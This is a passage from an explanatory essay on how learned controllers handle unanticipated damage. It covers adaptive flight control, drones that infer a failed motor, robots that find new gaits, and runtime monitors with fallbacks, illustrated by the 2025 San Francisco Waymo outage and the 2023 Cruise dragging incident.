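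They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, and the simulated plane completed its flight with the same damage. The new controller used more measurements and accounted for how motion about one axis affects the others. It also calculated how much of the error arose because a surface had reached the end of its travel, and did not learn from that part. An older design would keep increasing its commands to a surface that could move no further. The reconstruction is good evidence that four decades of theory had produced a better way to handle a weakened control surface.

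The simulation is weaker evidence about the crash. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recordings, worked from the radio transcript and assumed the 80% loss. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) used reconstructed flight data and found failures in the electrical power, instruments and flight control. In the simulation, the wing-rocking was not excessive and the plane never recovered from its spin, neither of which matches the real flight. Dydek and colleagues nevertheless wrote that with modern controllers all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. That doesn't follow from a simulation of one assumed fault, and a better control law would not have corrected false instrument readings or a misread display.

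The test also suited the new controller because the fault was a loss of control effectiveness, which the controller's equations include as a term. Its learning rule assumes that the sign of that term, and therefore the direction in which each control acts, is known. The rule doesn't cover a control that might have reversed, as in the example where b is +0.5 or −0.5.

### A drone that works out which motor has stopped

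Researchers at Caltech originally developed Neural-Fly to fly drones precisely in strong winds. The method first trains a neural network offline, using flight data, to represent the aerodynamic forces that a simple model of the drone leaves out. During flight, the network stays fixed while the controller continually adjusts a small set of coefficients used to combine the network's outputs.

Unlike wind, which adds a force, a dead motor changes what the controller's commands do. In *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, O'Connell, Cho and colleagues therefore added an estimate of each motor's effectiveness, from 1 for a healthy motor to 0 for a dead one. The controller compares the drone's measured motion with the motion its commands should have produced, and looks for the effectiveness values that best explain the difference. A penalty on every departure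 from 1 favors estimates in which few motors have failed. Without it, the controller might attribute one motor's failure to small losses of effectiveness in all eight. The controller then recalculates how to share the work among the remaining motors.

The training data came from ten minutes of manual flying with no motor failures. O'Connell and colleagues then shut off motors in real flight on a 9.4-kilogram drone with eight rotors, as it followed a rectangular course at 7.5 metres per second. The table gives the average peak error over four failures of an outer motor:

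| Controller | Roll error | Yaw error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard autopilot, no adaptation | 8.4° | 12.9° |
| Neural-Fly alone | 9.9° | 15.7° |
| Neural-Fly with motor estimates | 7.5° | 7.0° |
| Same reallocation, told at once which motor failed | 3.6° | 1.9° |

On the same course, Neural-Fly alone had an average position error 74% larger than that of the standard autopilot, which did not adapt. It treated the effect of the dead motor as an outside force and kept sending commands that assumed the motor worked. With the motor estimates added, the error was 48% smaller than the standard autopilot's. The motor estimates also depended on Neural-Fly's model of the aerodynamic forces. Without such a model, they worked in a hover but not in forward flight, when air resistance could look like a failing motor.

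The full system took 0.66 seconds to identify the failed motor. Telling it about the failure directly more than halved the roll error and cut the yaw error by nearly three-quarters, so even that short delay made control much worse. Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail* explains why engineers might still prefer to infer faults rather than detect them directly. Each rotor could need separate sensors for its structure, motor and wiring, and these add weight and can fail themselves.

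O'Connell and colleagues present the method as a way to handle failures that designers did not foresee. This is partly justified, because the controller needs no list of causes and had not trained on a failed motor. But the designers still decided what form a fault could take. Eight numbers between 0 and 1 can represent any mixture of weak and dead motors, but not a motor that runs backwards, a bent arm that tilts a rotor, or a faulty position sensor. The drone also had enough rotors to stay controllable after losing one.

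The system also keeps sending the failed motor its normal share of the commands, so that it can keep updating its estimate with evidence of whether that motor responds.

Learned controllers can handle some faults without re-estimating the aircraft. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tested a frozen learned controller in simulation on a drone with three thrusters weakened by 10% to 20% and the fourth strengthened by 10%, a change it had not trained on. The controller still recovered from strong pushes, but from a much narrower range of them than with healthy thrusters. A conventional controller that planned with a model of the healthy drone failed almost every push test, though the researchers expected it to improve significantly if given information about the fault.

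*An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) describes a controller that re-estimates its model of the aircraft only when the measured accelerations differ from the predicted ones by more than a threshold. When a stuck rudder causes such a difference, the controller updates the model and shifts control to the healthy surfaces, and tracking recovers after a short disturbance. As with the F-15's dead zones, a high threshold delays the response, while a low one lets the controller adapt to noise.

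### Recent flights of learned controllers

In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in flight tests with a person supervising. The aircraft is one of several converted F-16s, and the work builds on earlier dogfights by the X-62A, a one-of-a-kind test jet. In August, Ryan (2026) reported in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* that the X-62A had used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position against a real T-38 jet. These flights demonstrate skilled manoeuvring, but they don't show that AI can control a damaged aircraft.

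The flight tests closest to this section's question used a Cessna Citation II business jet in November 2022 and August 2023. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) tested a controller that began each trial with no aircraft model or earlier training. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, it moved the control surfaces in a set pattern and estimated how the jet responded. It then used that estimate to improve its control rule through reinforcement learning. A small continuous wobble in the commands provided new data throughout, like the probe in the worked example.

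Sixteen of the 21 trials met the researchers' criteria. In two of the five failures, the controller had estimated model parameters with the wrong sign, and in one of those it sent reversed commands to the aircraft. The sign error is the same as mistaking b = +0.5 for b = −0.5, and it happened on a real, undamaged jet. All five failures came in the first ten trials, when the controller finished learning before the test began. In the last eleven, which all succeeded, it kept learning throughout. The researchers were also refining the test signals and the length of the learning phase as they went, so continuous learning may not be the only reason the later trials succeeded.

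To see whether the controller would adapt, the pilots lowered the landing gear on one trial and extended the flaps by 15 and then 40 degrees on two others. The controller followed the commanded roll rates each time, with some oscillation at 40 degrees, and its learned parameters differed between configurations. But none of the trials involved a real or simulated failure, and the pilots made each change and steadied the aircraft before switching the controller on. The controller handled pitch or roll but not both at once, and it followed commands from a computer instead of a pilot.

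A sudden failure would also leave less time for a controller to learn. The Citation's controller spent at least 20 seconds learning how the aircraft responded before taking over, but the X-15 began to break up 17 seconds after its final oscillation started.

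## Robots that find a new way to move after damage

The Citation's controller had to learn how the jet responded before it could fly it. A damaged walking robot can sometimes skip that step and try other gaits until one works. It doesn't have to find out whether a leg is broken, missing or unpowered, so nobody has to list those possibilities in advance. Researchers have shown this on real robots with two methods, both of which rely on the robot surviving its mistakes. One searches a stored collection of gaits, and the other trains a single controller on so many robot bodies that it can adjust to a new one as it walks.

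### A map of gaits for the healthy robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, call their method intelligent trial and error. They tested it mainly on a six-legged robot with 18 motors. Thirty-six numbers define each gait, and each number can take 21 values, so there are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ possible gaits. A damaged robot could never search that many, so the researchers did most of the searching beforehand in a simulation of the healthy robot.

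The researchers sorted gaits by the share of time each leg touches the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With six legs, that makes 5⁶, or 15,625, kinds of gait. The program takes a stored gait, changes a few of its numbers at random and simulates five seconds of walking. If the new gait goes further than the stored one of the same kind, it replaces it. After 40 million rounds, or about two weeks on one computer, the program had filled a "behaviour-performance map" with about 13,000 gaits and a predicted speed for each.

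When the robot's speed drops by more than a set amount, it stops and searches the map:

1. Choose the gait with the highest predicted speed, with a small bonus for gaits whose predictions are uncertain.
2. Walk with it for a few seconds and measure the speed with the robot's own depth camera.
3. Correct the prediction for that gait and, by smaller amounts, the predictions for similar gaits.
4. Stop if the best speed measured so far is at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait. Otherwise, return to step 1.

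The third step keeps the number of trials low. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for a gait and the damaged robot reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.25. If a second gait differs only in keeping one leg on the ground for 25 percentage points more of the time, the researchers' settings lower its prediction by about 75% of the shortfall, say from 0.29 to 0.10. If instead one gait never lifts that leg and the other never puts it down, the correction is only about 6% of the shortfall, and 0.29 becomes 0.27. One bad trial therefore rules out a whole family of similar gaits. In one run with a missing leg, the good gaits that remained were mostly those that had hardly used that leg, although nothing in the program represents a missing leg.

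### Eight trials in about a minute

Cully and colleagues tested the real robot undamaged and in five damaged conditions, 40 times each. They compared the gaits it found with a standard hand-designed gait that moves the legs in two groups of three:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by trial and error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
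| One leg unpowered | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to the tip of one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

For the shortened, unpowered and missing legs, the median search took 66 seconds and 8 trials, and 95% of searches finished within 134 seconds. The robot with the repaired leg needed 29 seconds and between 3 and 4 trials. In 2 of the 240 runs, the search reached its limit of 20 trials and the robot kept the best gait it had found.

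The hand-designed gait needs all six legs and can't adjust, so beating it after an amputation shows little. A fairer baseline is the 0.32 metres per second that the same method achieved on the undamaged robot. The robot kept 53% to 75% of that speed after losing all or part of one or two legs, which would usually be enough to walk back for repairs. Much of this success came from the map, because the same kind of search found no working gaits without it. The method also worked on an eight-jointed robot arm under 14 different faults, usually in less than 30 seconds.

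A map of the healthy robot is useful only if some of its gaits still work after the damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) notes that methods of this kind often rely on the damaged robot behaving much like the pre-damage simulation. Many of a six-legged robot's gaits still work after it loses a leg, but a two-legged robot has no legs to spare. The search also depends on measuring speed, so a frozen camera would make every gait look useless, much as the frozen sensor misled the adaptive controller in the earlier example.

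### Learning without a reset

*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a method that lets a damaged robot learn without being returned to its starting position after each trial, as most trial-and-error methods require. The robot, also six-legged, chose a movement from a map of about 1,500, carried it out for three seconds, corrected its predictions and planned again from wherever it had ended up. With one leg missing, the real robot took a median of 13 movements to reach each target in an open arena, compared with 28 when it planned with the map but did not learn from the results. With an obstacle in the way, the figures were 18 and 25.

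The robot needed up to a minute of computing between movements and relied on a motion-capture system to locate itself and the obstacles. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues acknowledge that better movements for the damaged robot probably exist outside the map, where the method can't find them.

*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026), a recent simulation study, shows how much of a drawback the trials themselves can be. Kim gave a six-legged robot 108 recovery tasks after amputations, broken legs and locked joints, without resetting it between trials. Kim scored its walking from 0 to 1 for speed, straightness, energy use and stability, then compared a new search method with one modelled on Cully's and with no adaptation.

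Kim's method ended with a better gait than either alternative, by 0.086 over no adaptation and by 0.106 over the Cully-style search. The Cully-style search therefore finished slightly worse, on average, than keeping the old gait. It also ended in very poor walking about 10 percentage points more often. The search had 24 gaits to choose from instead of 13,000 and always ran for ten short trials, so this was not a replication. But without resets, a bad trial can leave the robot in a position from which even a good gait fails, which may explain part of the result.

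When the score also included walking during the search, Kim's method did almost the same as doing nothing. With a locked joint, the old gait still worked fairly well, and the robot appeared to lose about as much by experimenting as it gained from the better final gait. After amputations and breaks, scores stayed low with every method.

Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, tested how well a robot could recover without a map. The simulated robots were soft bodies built from a grid of blocks, some of which expand and contract to move the robot. Zhang disabled 20% of these active blocks and gave the search nine trials to find a better gait. The search improved 69 of 75 bodies that had not been used during development, even on the worse of two damage patterns for each body. Zhang had sealed this test set before trying any method on it and counted every failed trial, so the result is unlikely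 to come from tuning or selection. The task was easier in other ways, though, because the program had information on which blocks had failed, the simulator reset the robot after every trial, and a robot could keep its old gait if the search found nothing better, so its score could not fall.

### A controller trained on 100,000 robots

In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one neural network to control about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. They generated the robots with joints, masses and motor settings that varied far more widely than is usual. The network receives no description of the body it controls, so it has to infer one from how the joints respond to its commands. It does this without a separate map or search.

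In training, LocoFormer could make several attempts with the same robot, and it kept its memory when the robot fell. Its score was the total over all the attempts, so an early fall lost points but could still lead to a higher total if the network used what had happened to walk better later. A network whose memory ended at each fall could not have learned to do this. A six-layer version can use about 18 seconds of past readings and commands, while earlier walking controllers used a few tenths of a second. Like the controller for the drone with a weak rotor, LocoFormer adapts through its memory, and its weights don't change after training.

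The researchers tested it in simulation on ten existing robots that were not in its training, with 1,000 variations of each on rough ground. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures progress towards a goal:

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer, after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Specialists, each trained on the robot it controlled | 0.99 |
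| Network given the robot's dimensions, but with a short memory | 0.78 |
| Older type of network with a memory, trained like LocoFormer | 0.37 |

Practice helped most on TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles, where the score rose from 0.87 to 0.96. These are strong results for unfamiliar bodies, but all ten robots were intact, so the scores don't measure recovery from damage.

The evidence on damage comes from demonstrations with real robots. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal locked one knee of a four-legged robot as it walked. The robot tipped forward, shifted its weight back onto the other three legs and was walking again after 2 to 3 seconds. When they cut off the lower part of its legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds (a caption in the same paper gives "tens of seconds"), then swung its thighs widely and moved off on its knees. They also had a robot walk on only its back legs, without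 ankle motors. It fell on its first attempt, but on the third it walked steadily, even when someone pushed it.

All three researchers work for Skild AI, a robot company, and they give no success rates for the real damage cases. It is therefore unclear how often the robot with the locked knee recovers. The 240 runs with the six-legged robot are better evidence about reliability, although staying upright was easier for that robot.

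Later papers have built on this idea or tested alternatives. *Learning Perceptive Platform Adaptive Locomotion Controllers for Quadrupedal Robots* (2026) limits the approach to four-legged robots to keep the computing manageable, since LocoFormer took about 500 times as much as a specialist controller. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reports that on altered four-legged robots, controllers that first estimated the body's properties generally did better than one that went straight from past experience to action, as LocoFormer does. Training on many bodies doesn't guarantee that a controller can handle a new one. *PolyMorph* (2026) compares several controllers meant for many bodies and finds that two earlier ones failed on some robots they had not trained on. One controller in the comparison could not walk at all with a three-legged version of the robot Raibo2.

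### Whether the damage was unanticipated

LocoFormer's training may have included robots very similar to the damaged ones. The generated robots varied widely in their joint limits and motor settings, and a robot whose knee barely bends is much like one whose knee has locked. A robot with short legs resembles one that has lost its lower legs. On the four levels of novelty, some of these faults may therefore be closer to an untried value than to a new kind of fault. Liu, Pathak and Agarwal reply that their generator could not produce three-legged robots, but they did not measure how close the nearest training robots came.

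The robot still walked after its lower legs were sawn off, and its designers did not have to anticipate that fault. This matters to anyone who has to rely on the robot. It is also progress over Marquis and Farhood's aircraft controller, which had no way to represent a jammed elevator.

However, the designers still had to anticipate damage when they chose a range of bodies, even though they didn't have to imagine each fault. The damaged machine has to resemble something their generator can make, or at least be close enough for the network to cope with. The generator and the demonstrations both varied bodies and motors, so the demonstrations offer little evidence about other kinds of fault, such as a sensor that gives the wrong angle.

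The same objection applies to intelligent trial and error. It sorts gaits by how much each leg touches the ground, a measure that seems suspiciously well suited to finding gaits that spare a damaged leg. Cully and colleagues tested other ways of sorting gaits in simulation, including by six measures drawn at random from a list of 63, and got much the same results. The method's success therefore does not seem to depend on a lucky choice of measure. However, the researchers chose all the damage themselves, and nearly all of it left the robot with several good legs.

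### Trials that the machine can survive

Trial and error works only when failures do little harm and there is time to try again. The six-legged robot took a median of eight trials. If each trial had a 5% chance of wrecking the machine, the chance of surviving all eight would be 0.95⁸, or 66%, so about a third of the machines would be lost. Bad trials did the six-legged robot little harm because it was small and walked on a laboratory floor. When it flipped over, the program recorded a speed of zero and tried something else.

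An airliner near the ground can't score zero on a failed trial and then try another movement. It also can't pause to compute between movements, as the robot in the arena did. Schrum and Gombolay (2019), in *When Your Robot Breaks*, call 66 seconds far too slow for a damaged aircraft. Even LocoFormer, which adapted in 2 to 3 seconds, stumbled while doing so, and the two-legged robot had to fall before it could walk. As the earlier example with the reversed control showed, there may be no safe first trial close to the limit of control.

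How much a damaged ground robot should experiment depends on its surroundings. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) contrasts an inspection robot in a factory with a rover on another planet. After a joint fault, the inspection robot might only need to limp to a safe place and wait for a mechanic, because further trials could worsen the damage or make the robot hit nearby equipment. Continued trials are easier to justify for the rover, since a mechanic is unlikely to reach it.

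Designers can limit the risk, but safer choices may give up some of the benefit. Zhang calculated that if the soft robots had adopted a new gait only when it stretched the damaged body no more than the old gait did, they would have kept about half of the average improvement. This rule covers only the final gait, so the trials leading up to it could still strain the body.

Schrum and Gombolay's controller chooses test manoeuvres by weighing how much each would reveal about the damage against the chance that the aircraft will return to a safe range of attitude and height. On a simulated Boeing 747 that had lost a third of its left wing, it detected the damage within 0.1 seconds, learned a new model in about 5 more, and regained stable flight after about 10. Without these tests, the controller could not learn the new model before it lost control of the aircraft.

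Ten seconds is fast enough to save some aircraft, but the simulation made the task easier. A simple linear formula could represent the damaged aircraft, but it may not work for a wing that tears in flight. The target speed was 50 metres per second, slower than a real 747 normally lands. The harder problem is that the controller judges whether a manoeuvre is safe using its current model, which the damage has just made wrong. The method allows for some error, but it assumes that the size of the likely error is known.

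### Rehearsing in a simulator

The robot could instead try out gaits in simulation and physically perform only the one that works. Farghdani and Chhabra (2025), in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, did this for a real six-legged robot, partly to avoid the further damage that physical trials can cause. For each set of missing legs, their program evolved 30 candidate gaits over 60 generations and simulated ten seconds of walking for each candidate. This came to about five hours of simulated walking, but the whole recovery took less than an hour.

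In two of the four damage cases, the robot fell over with its old gait. Using the new gaits, it covered nearly 70 centimetres in ten seconds with one leg missing, and 28 or 53 centimetres with two missing, depending on which two. It walked less far and turned more than the simulation had predicted, which Farghdani and Chhabra attribute partly to a simplified model of friction and play in the joints. The robot needed no physical trials, but only because they had told the program which legs were missing, a diagnosis that intelligent trial and error doesn't require. The simulation also treated a partly damaged leg as completely missing.

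Rehearsal in a simulator can be much faster when the robot's own measurements are used to correct the simulator. In *Learning on the Fly*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the difference between a drone's measured acceleration and the acceleration predicted by a simple simulator. They added this correction to the simulator and retrained the drone's controller in it while the drone kept flying. The controller adjusted to a new disturbance within 5 seconds of training. In hovering tests with a large disturbance, its average error was 0.11 metres, compared with 0.23 metres for a learned controller that was given an estimate of the disturbance but not retrained.

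Five seconds would be quick enough for many emergencies if the old controller could keep the drone in the air that long. But Pan and colleagues tested disturbances such as wind and extra loads, not damage, and their correction covers only the forces that push the drone off course. The simulator assumes that the drone turns exactly as commanded. A drone with a dead motor would not, so the controller would be trained in a simulator that gets the drone's turning wrong.

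## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and falling back to a safe action

A damaged robot on a laboratory floor can fall over and try again, but a car in traffic or an airliner near the ground usually can't. For such machines, engineers can use the learned controller only in normal conditions and have a separate program, called a monitor, check for trouble. When the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback takes over, which may be a simpler controller or a single action such as braking to a stop. The learned controller then doesn't have to handle every unanticipated fault. But the monitor has to detect the fault in time and the fallback has to be safe in a situation nobody planned for, and driverless cars have had trouble with both.

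### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture, or runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a rescue. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Auto GCAS system then detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The system needed information only about where the jet was heading, so it could act without detecting why nobody was flying.

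The same arrangement works when a learned controller replaces the pilot. Since the monitor checks only where the machine is heading, engineers can verify the monitor and the fallback once and then retrain the controller as often as they like. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should already have some grounds for confidence in the controller itself, and use runtime assurance to increase that confidence. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, uses Simplex as the last layer of protection because design work, testing and proof cannot guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its designers anticipated.

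The fallback has to take over while it can still succeed. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but it can no longer stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the machine can stay safe from then on. The monitor predicts what state each command from the learned controller would put the machine in one step later, and lets the command through only if that state is in the safe set. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately, while the machine is still in a state the fallback can handle.

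For a car whose fallback is to brake, the safe set follows from school physics. A car moving at speed v and braking at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. If the brakes act only after a delay t, it first travels another vt. The latest point at which the fallback can take over is therefore at a distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

from the obstacle. At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, this gives:

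| Delay before the brakes act | Healthy brakes (5 m/s²) | Brakes at half strength (2.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 80 m |
| 0.5 seconds | 50 m | 90 m |
| 2 seconds | 80 m | 120 m |

With healthy brakes and a half-second delay, the monitor hands over at 50 metres and the car stops just in time. If an unanticipated fault halves the braking, the monitor still uses the braking figure for healthy brakes and hands over at 50 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at 51 km/h. Hobbs and colleagues state the general rule that a safety guarantee derived from a model is invalid once the real machine differs significantly from the model.

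If the monitor always assumed weak brakes, it would interrupt a car with good brakes 90 metres from every obstacle, and the learned controller would rarely be in control in city traffic. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to reduce such unnecessary interruptions for mobile robots by recalculating the safe region for current conditions and choosing among several fallback controllers. Their system kept an imitation-learned controller safe when they injected faults, although they chose the faults themselves.

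Other researchers have relaxed different parts of the design. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, checked the fallback's commands during operation instead of requiring advance proof that it was safe. Even a neural network could then serve as the fallback. In simulation, groups of F-16s avoided collisions although their networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently after taking over. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found a way to return control to the learned controller and retrained it on the situations that had triggered the fallback. All these checks still depend on a model of how the machine responds.

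### Missed alarms, false alarms and delay

A monitor can miss an unfamiliar situation or raise a false alarm. Suppose a fleet makes a million trips, and the learned controller would crash in an unfamiliar situation on 100 of them. The fallback prevents the crash whenever the monitor raises an alarm. But the fallback itself causes an accident once in 1,000 uses, because another driver may run into a car that stops unexpectedly.

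| Monitor | Crashes it misses | False alarms | Accidents caused by falling back | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 95%, with false alarms on 1% of ordinary trips | 5 | About 10,000 | About 10 | About 15 |
| Catches 99%, with false alarms on 10% of ordinary trips | 1 | About 100,000 | About 100 | About 101 |

The most sensitive monitor misses only one crash, but it doesn't make the fleet any safer. Even the better setting produces about 100 false alarms for every real one, because dangerous situations are so rare. This matters a lot if a person has to respond to each alarm.

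Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the monitor wait for more evidence. A monitor that takes ten readings a second and wrongly flags 1% of them gives a false alarm about every ten seconds. If it waits for three flagged readings in a row, and its errors are independent, it gives a false alarm about once in 28 hours. The two extra readings take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. In practice, waiting prevents fewer false alarms than this, because errors are seldom independent. Low sun, for example, can spoil every picture from a camera for minutes.

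### How software detects unfamiliarity

The braking monitor needs the correct position and model of the car, and an unanticipated fault can make either one wrong. Engineers therefore also build monitors to detect unfamiliar situations.

One method measures how far the current readings lie from the training data. On the Boeing 777 that lost thrust near Heathrow, a command for high power and a low level of thrust were each ordinary, but the combination was unusual. A monitor that checked each reading against its own normal range would have missed the problem. One that measured the distance from the usual combinations could have raised an alarm, though an alarm would have done little good at 720 feet with both engines failing.

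Another method is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar in situations like those in training and to differ elsewhere, so a large difference is a warning that the situation may be unfamiliar. But networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, much as the separately written programs in Littlewood's account failed together.

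Both methods measure how unusual a scene's data are, so they may miss a scene made of ordinary things in an odd arrangement, such as a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights. That example comes from *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023), by Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues. Their monitor uses a language model to judge, from a description of what the car's vision system has detected, whether anything in the scene could make the car behave incorrectly. This approach is promising for unanticipated events because language models are trained on descriptions of far more situations than any car has encountered, but it is slow. In 2024 several of the same researchers paired it with a fast check that flags odd scenes. While the language model is selecting a response, the robot follows the Simplex switching rule with an allowance for the delay, making only movements that keep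 all its fallbacks available.

Detectors work much less well when the novelty is subtle. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared detectors for a network trained on everyday photographs. It scored each detector by how often it ranked an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. One of the best scored about 96% when the unfamiliar pictures were plainly different from the training categories, but only about 78% when they were similar. Neither score would be high enough for a detector to catch 95% of subtle novelties at the 1% false-alarm rate in the table.

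Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. The small aircraft with a fluttering aileron faced a new kind of fault but flew almost normally, so an alarm would have been a nuisance. The frozen sensor in the earlier example gave a familiar reading while the machine was heading for destruction.

### What a detector cannot learn from familiar data

Better training would not remove all of these errors. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that if familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, a program trained only on familiar data, however much of it, cannot come close to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data.

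For example, suppose a sensor on a healthy machine gives readings spread evenly from 0 to 10. One fault produces readings only between 5 and 10, and another only between 0 and 5. The best detector for the first fault flags everything above 5. It catches every faulty reading but also flags half the healthy ones, so its error rate is 25% if healthy and faulty readings count equally. For the second fault, the same detector catches no faulty readings and still flags half the healthy ones, so its error rate is 75%. The training data come only from the healthy machine, so they are identical in both cases, and the program cannot use them to choose between detectors, however much data it has.

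Fang and colleagues also found that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because the set of detectors the program can choose from is too limited for the range of possible inputs. They did prove that detection can be learned under certain restrictions on the familiar and unfamiliar data, and they developed the theory further in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection becomes learnable in some of the cases previously ruled out if the amount of training data required may differ from one kind of novelty to another. More data would still make no difference in the sensor example.

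These theorems apply to detectors that must work for every possible novelty, so a detector could still be useful for many of the novelties that actually occur. But every detector relies on some assumption about what novelties look like. Designers who use one no longer have to list the possible faults, but they still have to guess how those faults will affect the data.

### The San Francisco power cut

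When the software in a Waymo car has low confidence about a situation, the car falls back to stopping, sending a request to a remote worker and waiting for an answer. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's cars reached dark traffic lights that same afternoon.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars had no notable problems in the first few hours of the San Francisco power outage. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described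 videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some press and official accounts mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Over 96% of the stops ended when the cars drove on by themselves, and people had to retrieve the cars in the remaining cases. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so a typical car could handle a typical dark signal. The fleet struggled because so many cars needed help at once.

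KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose each request takes an operator 30 seconds, so 70 operators can answer 140 a minute. If each car asks for help once every half hour, the fleet sends 100 requests a minute and nobody waits long. Then the power fails in one city, and 800 cars there start asking for help every three minutes, which would raise the total to about 340 requests a minute. Cars waiting for an answer send no new requests, so the queue grows until the fleet sends only 140 a minute. By then every request takes about seven minutes, even in cities that still have power.

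These request rates are invented, but they show why a ratio of helpers to cars that works on a normal day can fail badly in an emergency. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Stopping to ask was sensible for a single car, but hundreds of cars doing it together blocked the streets.

The delays affected the emergency services. According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls totalled more than two and a half hours, mostly on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire crew's way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation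 where the power cut began. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

The city's records probably miss many incidents, since its staff had more urgent work than documenting them. The city and Waymo also disagree on some details. The city counts at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knows of two. But they agree on the main cause, and Waymo apologised at a public hearing in March 2026.

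Waymo has since updated its software to give cars information about regional power cuts, so they ask for confirmation less often. Staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example above, if the 800 cars asked every 15 minutes instead of every three, the fleet would send about 127 requests a minute and the queue would disappear. This should help a lot in the next power cut. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, also lists a new system for deciding which problems staff should handle first. At the hearing, however, Waymo declined to say how many remote operators it would have for a given number of cars, or when it would have more capacity.

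An earthquake would be harder to handle than a power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency crews after an earthquake, flood or fire. It also notes that the power cut knocked out cellular networks. A fallback that depends on a cellular connection can therefore fail in the emergency that triggers it.

### When pulling over was the harmful action

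Some driverless cars pull over to the kerb after a collision to avoid blocking traffic. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise wrote in its recall report that the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a scrape along the side of a car. The fallback worked as planned, but in a situation its designers had not considered. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change what they do after a collision.

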